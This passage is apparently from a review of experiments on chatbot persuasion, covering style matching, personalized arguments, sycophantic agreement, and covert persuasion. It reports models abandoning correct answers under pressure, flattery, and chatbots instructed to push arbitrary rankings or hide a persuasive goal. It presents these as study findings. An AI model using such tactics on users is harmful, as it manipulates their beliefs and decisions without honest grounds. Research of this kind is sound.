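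To test whether Llama's stance had become firmer or only its style, Cheon had a judge compare its replies to neutral and sceptical users. The judge picked the reply to the sceptical user as asserting the consensus more strongly in 63.6% of pairs. Cheon takes this as a change of stance, but a judge could also choose a reply because it sounds more emphatic. Listing the claims each reply commits to would be a better test.

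Llama's firmness also had limits. Its rebuttals of vaccine myths became slightly weaker when the user was sceptical. Over five turns of growing pressure about climate change, it corrected myths more firmly but stated the basic facts less firmly, a shift that would not have been visible from a single question.

An answer can also change while its tone stays the same. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave six older models hints toward a wrong answer, sometimes attributing them to a Stanford professor, and had the models either answer at once or reason first. Reasoning usually made the models less likely to give in. When the wrong hint came from the professor, Qwen2.5 gave up a correct answer 84% of the time without reasoning and 21% of the time with it, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 16% to 25% with reasoning. The hints barely affected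 the length, sentence structure or emotional tone of the written reasoning. When models gave in, the content of their reasoning showed signs such as arithmetic mistakes, invented facts and one-sided arguments.

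## Experiments in which a chatbot's style is matched to the user

In the experiments below, unlike in audits, real users talked to an assistant whose manner the researchers controlled, and in most cases they then gave an opinion or made a choice. In the most careful experiment, arguments based on a person's circumstances changed more decisions, while a style fitted to the person's personality had no reliable effect. The other experiments give little reason to think that style has a reliable effect, though most were too small to rule out a modest one.

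Researchers in this field measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse. After reading a matched reply, the parent in the vaccine example might like the assistant more, say she trusts it more, become more convinced that the schedule is safe, or book the appointment. Any of these can happen without the others. Only the last two, belief shift and reliance, are directly relevant to steering.

### Style and personal details, varied separately

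Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 Americans who had invested in stocks to rank three drug companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but unnamed, and each came with market data, a case for buying and a case against. Participants then discussed their ranking for up to ten minutes with an assistant built on GPT-5.4 and ranked the companies again. The assistant argued throughout for a ranking that it presented as its own judgement, but the researchers had given it one of the six possible rankings in rotation, whatever the participant thought.

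Half the participants got an assistant whose style fitted their answers to a personality questionnaire. A very extraverted person, for example, got bold, talkative replies with exclamation marks and emojis. The other half got plain sentences in a flat tone. Separately, half the participants got an assistant that knew their age, job, income, household and values, and that tied every reply to a fact about their life. It might tell someone that "you'd rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip". In all four combinations, the assistant used the same evidence and the same six steps of argument.

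To measure whether people moved toward the assistant's ranking, Rahman and colleagues counted how far out of place each stock was:

movement = (distance from the AI's ranking before) − (distance from it after)

The distance between two rankings is the total number of places by which the three stocks' positions differ. If a participant ranks the stocks B, A, C and the assistant argues for A, B, C, then A and B are each one place off, so the distance is 2. If the participant then adopts the assistant's ranking, the distance falls to 0 and the movement is 2.

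For each kind of adaptation, style and personal details, the table compares the 120 people who got it with the 120 who didn't, so every participant is counted once in each comparison.

| Average outcome | Flat style | Fitted style | No personal details | Personal details |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Changed their ranking | 40.8% | 53.3% | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Movement toward the AI's ranking | 1.25 | 1.22 | 0.98 | 1.48 |
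| Shift in willingness to invest, toward the AI's view | 29.2 | 25.8 | 27.4 | 27.6 |
| Thought the AI's ranking was right (1–7) | 5.46 | 5.35 | 5.38 | 5.42 |
| Liked the AI (1–5) | 4.08 | 4.11 | 4.19 | 4.00 |
| Felt influenced by the AI (1–7) | 4.79 | 4.86 | 4.46 | 5.20 |

Personal details clearly made people more likely to change their ranking, and moved their rankings closer to the assistant's. The fitted style also seems to have made more people reconsider, but that difference was no longer significant after Rahman and colleagues corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. Even if the difference is real, it would be poor evidence of steering, because people who got the fitted style moved no further toward the assistant's ranking than people who got the flat one.

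A rough calculation from the published averages gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.4 to +0.4 for the effect of style on movement. The effect of personal details was 0.5. Style therefore probably had a weaker effect than personal details in this experiment, but an effect half as large as that of personal details could have gone undetected.

The result for personal details is more worrying because the assistant would have used the same details to argue for any of the six rankings, depending on when the participant arrived. A cautious nurse with two children might have been told that her caution favoured company A, while an identical nurse who arrived next was told that it favoured company C. A person's circumstances can be a good reason to prefer one investment to another, since someone close to retirement should care more about risk, but the additional movement here can't be explained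 by advice that suited people better.

However, personal details made almost no difference to another measure in the table. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to invest in each company, and Rahman and colleagues subtracted the change for the assistant's least favourite company from the change for its favourite. Rankings can flip when someone is nearly indifferent between two companies, so personal arguments may have changed close rankings without making anybody much keener on the assistant's choice. That would still matter to a company whose product is one of two similar options, but it is a weaker influence than a change of conviction.

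People who got personal arguments didn't rate the assistant as more correct, intelligent or trustworthy, and if anything they liked it slightly less. They noticed the tailoring and reported feeling more influenced. Their views shifted even though they recognized the tactic, whereas the persuasion knowledge model suggests that people who recognize a tactic will often resist it. Their views might have shifted further if they hadn't noticed, but this design can't test that.

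Participants who started further from the assistant's ranking thought its advice was less sound but moved more towards it. Much of this difference arises because people who start closer have less room to move. When Rahman and colleagues measured movement as a share of the available room, people who started far away and people who started near moved by about the same share. Doubting the advice therefore seems to have given the first group no extra protection. People with less investment experience also felt more influenced than experienced investors, but the differences in their behavior were too uncertain to rely on.

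### What the fitted style was fitted to

This experiment tests the effect of personal details better than it tests linguistic accommodation. Rahman and colleagues matched the assistant's style to participants' answers on a personality questionnaire, not to how they wrote. If an extravert typed in short, flat, lower-case messages, an assistant that replied with exclamation marks and emojis would have moved away from that user's style.

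The study also compared the fitted style only with a flat one, never with a style fitted to somebody else. If the fitted style had worked, its liveliness might have been the reason. It didn't work, but a negative effect of the emojis could have hidden a benefit from the match. Giving some introverts the extravert's style, and some extraverts the introvert's, would have separated the effect of matching from the effect of the style itself.

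The style adaptation was also much weaker than the one based on personal details. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how similar the assistant's manner was to their own and how tailored it was to them. The fitted style scored 5.23 and the flat style 4.72. The corresponding scores for personal details were 5.57 and 3.39. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one version of each adaptation, and that a closer style match might have had more effect.

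Rahman and colleagues and *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) both describe an earlier experiment by Ruijten that deliberately matched personality and found the same gap between liking and persuasion. People ranked restaurants with help from a computer system that was either dominant or submissive. Dominant people preferred the dominant system and submissive people preferred the submissive one, but matching did not make either system more persuasive. The dominant system persuaded people more overall, although they liked it less.

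### Copying the user as the conversation goes on

Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, tested something closer to ordinary accommodation. They had 162 Americans chat with a companion chatbot for ten minutes. For half of them, a program counted the function words in the user's last five messages before each reply and used the counts to instruct the chatbot, for example to be casual, friendly and social. The other half got a chatbot with a fixed instruction to be "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal".

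Participants were more satisfied with the steady chatbot than with the adaptive one, and found it more personal and more human. They also trusted it slightly more and felt slightly more rapport with it, but those differences weren't significant. They even thought the steady chatbot adapted more to their way of talking (4.14 against 3.74 on a five-point scale).

Brandt and Wang suggest that the adaptive chatbot's changes in style made it seem incoherent, which would fit expectancy violations theory. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. They also tested seven outcomes, and a simple correction for that would raise the p-value for satisfaction, their strongest result for style, from .009 to .063, just above the usual threshold of .05.

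The two chatbots also had about the same average LSM, the function-word score described earlier, so the adaptive one didn't match its users more closely on average. But the steady chatbot's score drifted down over the conversation, while the adaptive one's held up better. The experiment therefore mainly compares a manner that keeps changing with one that doesn't. It gives designers a reason not to rewrite an assistant's instructions at every turn. It provides little evidence about an assistant that adopts the user's style in its first reply and keeps it, as GPT-4o mostly did in the chat logs that Chen and colleagues studied.

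It also shows how unreliable people's impressions of matching can be. Surveys that ask users whether an assistant "sounded like me" may be measuring how coherent or pleasant it was. Rahman and colleagues partly avoided this problem by also using another model to rate the transcripts, and it too rated the fitted style as more adapted.

Brandt and Wang didn't measure beliefs, but two student theses looked at persuasion. In *Large-scale Linguistic Mimicry* (2024), a master's-level project at the University of Chicago, GPT-4 learned to write like particular users. It mimicked them about as well as people mimic each other in conversation, but arguments in the reader's own style were no more effective than general ones. This negative result comes from the most direct test of the idea that people believe what sounds like them.

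In *Why Are You Arguing With Me?* (McMahon, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, 20 participants each had six short debates with chatbots. The chatbot was meant to match the participant's style in three debates and to sound different in the other three. Participants trusted the matching chatbot slightly more, but the mismatched one shifted their opinions slightly more. Neither difference was significant, though a sample of this size can reliably detect only a large difference, of roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation. McMahon also found that reactions to the mismatched chatbot were more extreme, with some people strongly persuaded and others put off entirely. This would be worth following up, but a few unusual participants could have produced the pattern in such a small sample.

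### Personal touches that weakened the argument

Personal details don't always make a chatbot more persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) invented a city planning a flood barrier, so that none of their 407 British participants could already have an opinion about it. Participants read an expert assessment that recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, decided whether to approve the budget, and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant, again built on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterwards, they made the budget decision and rated their confidence again.

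Every assistant used the same arguments. Some also explained them through the participant's job, studies or hobbies, after announcing they would. Some were warm, meaning they praised the participant's questions and added emojis. The plain assistant, which did neither, reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding either personal explanations or warmth alone made the assistant about 7 points less effective. An assistant with both was about 4 points less effective than the plain one, a difference small enough to be chance.

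The most likely reason that personal details helped in one experiment and hurt in the other is that the assistants used them differently. Rahman and colleagues' assistant connected people's income and priorities to the choice in front of them, while Yazan and colleagues' assistant drew analogies. To give an invented example, it might have told a keen gardener that the experts were like someone who waters a plant far too often. The analogy may be clear, but it gives no reason to think that a flood budget is too high. Yazan and colleagues suggest that such material may have diluted the real arguments, and the personalized answers were about 21 words longer. On the ladder used here, their assistant adapted its examples, while Rahman and colleagues' assistant also adapted its framing.

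Telling participants about the tailoring may also have mattered. Yazan and colleagues told participants in the tailored groups that the assistant would use their background, and the assistant repeated this in its answers, which may have made the tailoring look like a sales technique. Rahman and colleagues' participants were not told about the tailoring, though most of them worked it out.

None of these additions detectably changed what people decided. With every version of the assistant, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it. A confident, well-organized case from an untailored assistant was enough to turn most people against the experts' advice. Nobody decided again without a conversation, so some people may have changed their minds just because they had to answer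 twice, but that wouldn't easily explain why nearly all the movement was in one direction.

If every participant in an experiment talks to a tailored assistant and many of them change their minds, the tailoring may not be the cause. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, 26.7% of people who got neither kind of adaptation still changed their ranking.

### Assistants that agree, and assistants that flatter

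Eder and colleagues compared matching a chatbot's manner to the user with matching its opinions, in conversations with 1,000 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant spent three to five minutes talking with a version of GPT-5 that the researchers had instructed to be either extroverted or introverted, and to argue either for or against something such as space exploration or taxes on the rich.

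People found the assistant much more appealing when it shared their opinion, and judged it more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive. Sharing their personality had little effect, except that introverts trusted the introverted assistant less than extroverts did and were less satisfied with it. Perhaps conversation between two reserved parties feels stilted. Introverts and extroverts responded equally well to the extroverted assistant.

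Yet people changed their opinions more after talking to an assistant that disagreed with them, even though they rated it as less persuasive. An assistant that already agrees with someone has less room to change their opinion. Part of the result may also be regression to the mean. People who give an unusually strong answer the first time tend to give a slightly milder one the second time, even if nothing happens in between. That drift looks like persuasion if the assistant disagreed with them and like resistance if it agreed. Eder and colleagues had no group that answered twice without a conversation, so they can't say how much of the change this accounts for. The assistant's personality made no difference to the amount of change.

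The more important question for steering is whether an agreeing assistant entrenches a view the user already has. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, studied this by varying agreement and praise separately. Their 224 American participants discussed driverless cars with GPT-4o, which opened with a balanced overview and asked for their opinion. One version then kept giving both sides, while another gave only points that supported the participant's opinion. Each version either complimented the participant or kept a neutral, professional tone.

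| Assistant | Seemed authentic (1–7) | View held steady or grew stronger |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agrees, with compliments | 3.55 | 67.9% |
| Agrees, neutral tone | 4.09 | 72.9% |
| Gives both sides, with compliments | 4.03 | 60.4% |
| Gives both sides, neutral tone | 3.71 | 57.1% |

Compliments made agreement seem fake, and one participant compared the chatbot to a "yes man". Without compliments, the same agreement seemed more sincere than a balanced answer did. One participant who got neutrally worded agreement noticed that the chatbot was agreeing with him but attributed this to his own "good points", though the researchers had told it to leave out all opposing arguments. People who look for sycophancy in gushing language could miss this kind of agreement.

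The right-hand column is much weaker evidence. It counts people whose views didn't change along with people whose views hardened, and most people hardly changed. With roughly 50 people in each group, even the gap between 72.9% and 57.1% could be due to chance. Sun and Wang also report the average change, which was slightly larger with the balanced assistants, and attitudes didn't shift significantly across the whole experiment. It is reasonable to conclude that quiet agreement seems sincere, but it's still unclear whether it entrenches people's views.

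There is some evidence that flattering agreement also affects how people judge their own conduct. Rahman and colleagues summarize work by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic AI made users more convinced that they were right. Users trusted and preferred it, even when its advice left them with less constructive intentions. The parent's situation is closer to this than to a chat about driverless cars, because she would be asking about her own decision, and "you know your baby" is the kind of affirmation that could settle it.

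Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study trusted flattery, while those in Sun and Wang's were suspicious of it. The results may differ because an attentive participant in Sun and Wang's study could notice the assistant changing its position. It presented both sides at first, then dropped one as soon as the user gave an opinion. Users would see no such change in an assistant that agreed with them from its first sentence.

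### Replies in the user's own dialect

Dialect is the purest test of the lowest level of the ladder, and matching it is the most likely to offend. In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), Jeffrey Basoah and colleagues compared assistants that used Standard American English with ones that used African American English or queer slang. The judges used African American English or queer slang themselves.

Yazan and colleagues report that people relied less on an assistant's advice when it used their own group's language variety. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people simply believed whoever sounded like them.

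The two groups reacted somewhat differently. People who used queer slang felt a stronger social presence, or sense that someone was there, from the assistant that used it. Many of their comments were positive or said it resonated with them. But others thought slang didn't suit an assistant's job, and one wrote, "When using AI, I do not need it to sound like a human being." Some pointed out that not everyone would understand the slang.

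Some speakers of African American English objected more sharply. One thought the standard assistant sounded intelligent and the one using the dialect sounded as if it didn't "know how to speak proper English". In this group, 15.6% of comments praised the standard assistant for being easy to understand, compared with 7.4% among users of queer slang. Explicit complaints were much rarer. For example, only 1.6% of comments called the dialect improper, so the comments don't show that speakers of African American English generally look down on it.

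People may have relied less on the assistant that used the dialect because they had absorbed the prejudice that a stigmatized dialect is a sign of ignorance, and applied it to the machine. They may expect software to use standard English and find anything else odd. Or the model may have imitated the dialect poorly, in which case they were right to be put off. A fluent speaker can hear a caricature that a developer would miss. Designers would need to respond differently to each explanation, but comparing two assistants can't show which is correct. Including replies written by real speakers of the dialect would help.

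Relying less on a chatbot doesn't necessarily protect users. If the parent took sound vaccine advice less seriously because of the dialect it was written in, the attempt to sound familiar would have harmed her. These results also may not apply to users who have asked for a particular dialect.

### Liked, trusted, followed and believed

Companies can easily find out whether users like their chatbots, but these experiments suggest that users' ratings reveal very little about how much a chatbot influences them. The table compares the outcomes. "No clear change" means that the researchers found no reliable difference, though one may exist.

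| Experiment | What the assistant did | Liking or trust | Belief or decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Fitted its style to a personality test | No clear change | No clear movement toward the AI |
| Rahman and colleagues | Used personal details in its arguments | No clear change | Rankings moved toward the AI |
| Brandt and Wang | Adjusted its style at every turn | Lower satisfaction | Not measured |
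| McMahon | Matched the user's style in a debate | No clear change | No clear change |
| Yazan and colleagues | Explained through the user's background, without warmth | No clear change in trust | Less belief shift, same decisions |
| Eder and colleagues | Shared the user's opinion | Higher | Less opinion change |
| *Not Like Us, Hunty* | Used the user's dialect or slang | Mixed reactions | Less reliance |

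No row shows higher liking or trust together with more movement toward the assistant's view. The experiments are too different to average. A company that measured only user satisfaction would have noticed nothing unusual about the personal arguments that shifted people's rankings. It might also have preferred an assistant that shared users' opinions, for reasons unrelated to the quality of its advice.

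Research on chatbot personalities that don't adapt to the user has found the same mismatch. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people talked about a charity with one of eight chatbots, each optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The overall personality didn't affect donations. But people who got a pessimistic chatbot felt worse, trusted it less and thought it less competent, yet still tended to give more. Rahman and colleagues interpret this as people giving money to relieve a bad mood, which would mean the chatbot influenced them by being unpleasant.

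Users can also like an assistant that serves them worse. Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Style*, had people find an embassy on a map. A friendly chatbot left them more satisfied than a curt one and was associated with more success, but the people who did best had no chatbot and followed written directions. Rahman and colleagues cite research on financial advice in which people felt more emotional trust toward the adviser persona that gave worse advice. They also cite an experiment with interfaces designed to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. The versions that prevented the most overreliance got the worst ratings.

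Genç and colleagues found that people who trusted the chatbot more were more likely to donate, and Yazan and colleagues found that people who thought the assistant competent were more likely to follow it. But these are differences between people, and someone inclined to trust chatbots may also be inclined to take their advice, whatever the style. To use trust as a stand-in for influence, researchers would need to show that changing the style raises trust and that the added trust then changes decisions. Yazan and colleagues looked for this effect and didn't find it. They also asked about trust only after people had decided, and someone who has just taken an assistant's advice has a reason to call it competent.

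In Yazan and colleagues' data, people who trusted the assistant's competence lost more confidence in the experts, while those who trusted it emotionally lost less. A single question about trust would not have separated these two kinds of trust.

### Small effects and short conversations

Most of these experiments could detect only fairly large effects. Rahman and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.37 standard deviations, which is close to the average effect of matched motives in the human research described earlier. The effect of matching style would probably be smaller. If it were 0.1 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of agreement to the 54th, an experiment of that size would produce a significant result only about one time in eight. Detecting it reliably would take roughly 1,600 people in each group.

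The null results on style matching count against the idea that an assistant can persuade people just by sounding like them. An effect that strong should have appeared by now, and in several experiments the difference was in the opposite direction. The results don't rule out a smaller effect.

These experiments also measured only immediate effects. Participants talked for a few minutes and answered questions straight away. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the conversation was still on the screen while they ranked the stocks again, and nobody checked whether the new rankings lasted a week. If style works only as a shortcut, its effects should fade, so these experiments may have measured them at their strongest. But Rahman and colleagues point out that trust and attachment can grow over repeated conversations, and they recommend following users for longer before dismissing style. A ten-minute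 session with an unfamiliar chatbot can't reproduce the experience of regular users who have shaped how their assistants talk, like those Volpato and colleagues interviewed.

The opposite is also possible. Users might tire of an assistant that copies them, or learn to discount it. Repeated use could give people more chances to catch bad advice, at least when they see the results. A parent who postpones her baby's vaccinations on an assistant's advice may never find out whether the advice was good.

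The stakes were also low, because the investors had no money at risk and the flood barrier didn't exist. People with more to lose might respond less to style, or more if they were anxious.

Rahman and colleagues and Yazan and colleagues both kept the quality of the arguments the same for everyone. That was the right way to isolate the adaptation, but it meant they couldn't tell whether the adaptation worked as a shortcut or prompted closer reading.

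## Experiments in which the argument is tailored to the person

An assistant can use the same style with everyone and still give different people different arguments. This is mostly framing, the fourth level of the ladder. Studies of tailored arguments have included far more people than studies of matched style, and they usually use political questions. Chatbots used to persuade people do change opinions, often by several points on a 100-point scale, but using information about the person adds little. In the largest trial, it added less than half a point.

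### The results that raised concern

In 2024, Sandra Matz and colleagues reported seven experiments, with 1,788 people in total, on ads and appeals that ChatGPT and its predecessor GPT-3 had written for particular kinds of people. The researchers gave short instructions, such as asking for an iPhone ad aimed at someone outgoing, or a speech on climate action for people who value loyalty. Of the 33 effects they tested, 30 went in the predicted direction and 20 were statistically significant.

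Like many of the human experiments on matched motives, most of these tests compared matched messages with mismatched ones, not with neutral ones. The last experiment made a better comparison, between ads ChatGPT wrote to suit each person's most distinctive trait and generic ads for the same products. People who saw a personalized ad for a weekend in Rome were willing to pay $117 more for the trip, on average, than people who saw a generic one. For sneakers, the difference wasn't significant. In all seven experiments, people rated messages or named hypothetical sums, so the results are better evidence of an ad's appeal than of anyone's beliefs.

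The other worrying result came from live debates, where GPT-4 was the most persuasive opponent when it had personal information about the participant. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) paired Americans with another person or GPT-4 to debate questions such as whether the penny should stay in circulation. Some opponents also received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. In the published version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), which covers 900 people, participants had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards when they debated GPT-4 with this information than when they debated a person.

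That comparison changes both the opponent and whether that opponent has the information. GPT-4 differs from a person in many ways unrelated to tailoring. The human debaters had to defend a side the researchers assigned at random, and they had only a few minutes to write each part of their case. Isolating the effect of tailoring requires comparing GPT-4 with the information to GPT-4 without it.

In the working paper, GPT-4 raised the odds by 81.7% with personal information and by 21.3% without it, compared with a human opponent. The information therefore raised the odds by roughly 50% (1.817 / 1.213 ≈ 1.50). That difference was only just significant (p = .04), and by a rough calculation its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 120%. This is fair evidence that tailoring helped GPT-4, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

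Human debaters who received the same information about the participant did no better with it. GPT-4's use of pronouns and emotional words, and the readability of its text, barely changed when it had the information, so any gain probably came from its choice of arguments rather than from sounding more like the participant.

Evidence that a model is more persuasive than people or advertisements doesn't show that tailoring works. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that seven leading models outperformed standard campaign ads in experiments with 19,145 people. That result leaves open whether the models need to know anything about their audience to be persuasive.

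### What made chatbots persuasive in the largest trial

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and rated the statement again. The models argued for assigned positions on 707 issues. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between these participants' final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

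"The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI" tested several ways of personalizing the argument. Some models received the participant's initial opinion rating and their written reasons for it. Others had extra training on conversations that came with this information and nine other facts, such as the participant's age, gender and party. In another version, a second model used all of this to choose the reply most likely to persuade that person. On average, personalization added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to a persuasive effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than 1 point.

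Other changes did much more. The starting points in the table differ because the researchers tested the changes on different sets of models.

| Change | Persuasion before (points) | Points added |
|---|---:|---:|
| Give the model personal information | 8.5 | 0.43 |
| Train it with ten times the computing power (predicted) | 10.6 | 1.59 |
| Tell it to rely on facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.29 |
| Use a second model to pick its most persuasive replies (open models) | 7.3 | 2.32 |
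| Hold a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 6.1 | 2.94 |
| Use the March 2025 GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 8.6 | 3.50 |

The last row compares two versions of GPT-4o that were about the same size but had different later training. OpenAI presumably wasn't trying to make the model more politically persuasive, but the update had about eight times as large an effect as personal information did.

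Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims a model made. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation between conditions. They randomized the instructions, not the number of claims, so fact-heavy replies may also have persuaded people by seeming confident or thorough. But *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) supports their explanation that supplying more information makes a model more persuasive. It covers 18,978 conversations and traces the AI's advantage over expert human persuaders to the quantity of information it supplied.

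Models told to reframe an issue in moral terms did worse than models told only to be as persuasive as they could, even though moral reframing has often worked when people try to persuade each other. A likely reason is that discussing values left less room for facts. The personal analogies in Yazan and colleagues' flood-barrier experiment may have had the same effect.

When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors look more like a by-product than the cause of its persuasiveness, because a Llama model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one told to use real information.

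This kind of argument can also promote false conclusions. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Participants also found the models that promoted conspiracies more informative and collaborative. Telling a model to use only accurate information made it far worse at promoting conspiracies. If these results carry over to health questions, twenty confident claims about vaccines in impersonal prose may change a parent's beliefs more, in either direction, than a reply that mentions her son's preschool.

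### Tailored and generic messages

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, compared tailored messages with generic ones more directly. They had GPT-4 argue against people's positions on immigration (1,862 people) or on teachers' political views in the classroom (1,819 people). Some participants read a generic message, and others read one that GPT-4 had tailored to their personal traits and beliefs. Two other groups had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 either argued directly or asked questions meant to draw out the participant's own reasons for changing position.

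Attitudes generally moved by about 2.5 to 4 points. Neither the tailored message nor the conversations did better than the generic message, and the questioning approach often did worst. The experiments could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points between approaches, so they would probably have missed a gain of 0.43 points. Their lack of a detectable effect is therefore compatible with the small effect in the larger trial.

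Argyle and colleagues also checked what GPT-4 had changed by having another model summarize the main argument of each text in one sentence, then comparing the summaries. The full texts of tailored and generic messages were distinguishable, but their summaries largely overlapped. GPT-4 seems to have presented much the same argument in different ways, although a one-sentence summary would miss a changed example or secondary reason. The null result is therefore stronger evidence against an effect of tailoring the presentation than against an effect of tailoring the argument itself.

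Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, had GPT-4 write messages using both the language and beliefs of Democrats or Republicans, without naming the party. Their 4,955 American participants read messages for or against vaccine mandates, deportations and the claim that US elections are rigged. Compared with messages GPT-4 wrote without playing a role, messages that matched the reader's party were 1.23 points more persuasive when they argued for a position and 1.28 points less persuasive when they argued against one, but neither difference was significant.

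A matched voice did sometimes beat the other party's voice, by 4.26 points in arguing that elections are rigged and by 3.69 points in arguing against vaccine mandates. These could be real effects on particular issues, or the mismatched voice may have put readers off. Participants recognized the intended party only 46% of the time, so GPT-4 may also have imitated the parties poorly. Copying a group's language and values together still gave no general advantage over writing plainly.

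The main results of Lin and colleagues' 2025 experiments on voters measure persuasion as a whole, though they are sometimes cited as evidence for tailoring. According to Smithsonian Magazine, American voters wrote down the reasons for their choice in the 2024 presidential election, and the researchers gave these to a chatbot that argued for either Harris or Trump. After about six minutes, Trump supporters had moved almost four points toward Harris, and Harris supporters more than two points toward Trump. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. Both the pro-Harris and pro-Trump chatbots had the voter's reasons, so comparing their results doesn't show what the reasons contributed.

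In the same experiments, a chatbot that argued for a voter's own candidate strengthened that voter's support. Sun and Wang's study of agreeing assistants was too small to settle whether agreement entrenches a view, but the voter experiments suggest that it can, at least when the assistant argues for the user's side instead of only agreeing.

### The same content in different styles

*How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (Xu, Zhou and Zhao, 2026) comes closer to isolating style. It reports three experiments with 618 people in total. In the first, 189 people in China compared pairs of messages about flu vaccination and smartwatches. GPT-4 wrote the two messages in each pair for people with opposite personalities, such as organized and careless people. Tailoring worked as expected in only one of the four combinations of trait and topic. Conscientious people preferred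 the vaccine message written for them more than other people did, by about 0.7 standard deviations.

The researchers read the messages and found that GPT-4 had changed the content along with the style. The smartwatch ad for practical people listed health monitoring and payments, while the one for artistic people described the watch as "a creative extension of your individuality". A reader might prefer the first ad simply because it describes what the watch does.

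In the second experiment, Xu and colleagues specified the product's main features in the instructions and varied only the style. Matching effects then appeared across several traits and topics. This is the best evidence so far that tailoring the style to a person can make the same content more appealing.

This work is weaker evidence that style changes beliefs. In the first experiment, participants saw both versions and said which was more persuasive, which draws attention to a contrast a chatbot user would never see. Eder and colleagues' results also showed that ratings of persuasiveness are a poor guide to changes of opinion. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a small study of chatbots that adapt to users' bodily signals, treats the two as separate outcomes for this reason. Finally, the claims in a message can still vary when its main features are held constant.

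Some styles also suited a topic regardless of the reader. In the first experiment, participants overall strongly preferred the down-to-earth vaccine message to the artistic one, by 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations. In the third, people generally preferred an outgoing style for a music festival and an agreeable one for donations. A designer who gave everyone the down-to-earth vaccine message would do well without knowing anyone's personality.

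### Influence that nobody announces

In the political trials, the chatbot argued openly, so participants had a chance to resist. It would be more worrying if an assistant that people use for everyday tasks quietly pushed a view for weeks. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

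Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The open conversation came at the end, so its effect probably had less time to fade, but fading is unlikely to explain the gap. In Hackenburg and colleagues' trial, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the 21 points faded at the same rate, about 8 would be left.

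Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument. This is a good point about economic policy, which most people seldom raise when they use a chatbot for everyday tasks. It is less reassuring about questions that users bring up themselves, as the parent with the vaccine appointment did.

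*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,500 people talked with a chatbot that a campaign had supposedly sent to promote a policy. Some first read the chatbot's actual instructions, including the order to conceal its persuasive goal, and reading them made the chatbot less persuasive. Secrecy therefore helped it persuade, so the small covert effect in the eight-week study doesn't mean that hiding a purpose weakens an argument. The covert chatbot in that study may have done poorly because it had few opportunities to persuade.

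A model may have little political effect unless it is told to argue. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models told to argue a side moved people's views, but the same models had no detectable effect when they simply provided information. The researchers could rule out even the smallest effect they had decided in advance would matter. Any political leanings the models had did not influence people's views in one conversation of this kind.

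Writing assistants work differently because they introduce the slant into text that users are composing as their own. In experiments that Williams-Ceci and colleagues published in 2026, people wrote about social issues with an assistant whose autocomplete suggestions favoured one side. Their attitudes moved toward that side, and most didn't notice the bias. Warning them about it didn't prevent the shift. The suggestions had this effect without being tailored to the writer's personality or values.

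People may come to believe what they have just written. Salvi and colleagues suspect that something similar happened in their debates, where people facing a human opponent moved slightly, on average, toward their assigned side. The shift among users of writing assistants also fits Pickering and Garrod's conjecture about loaded words, because users who accept a suggestion adopt the assistant's wording.

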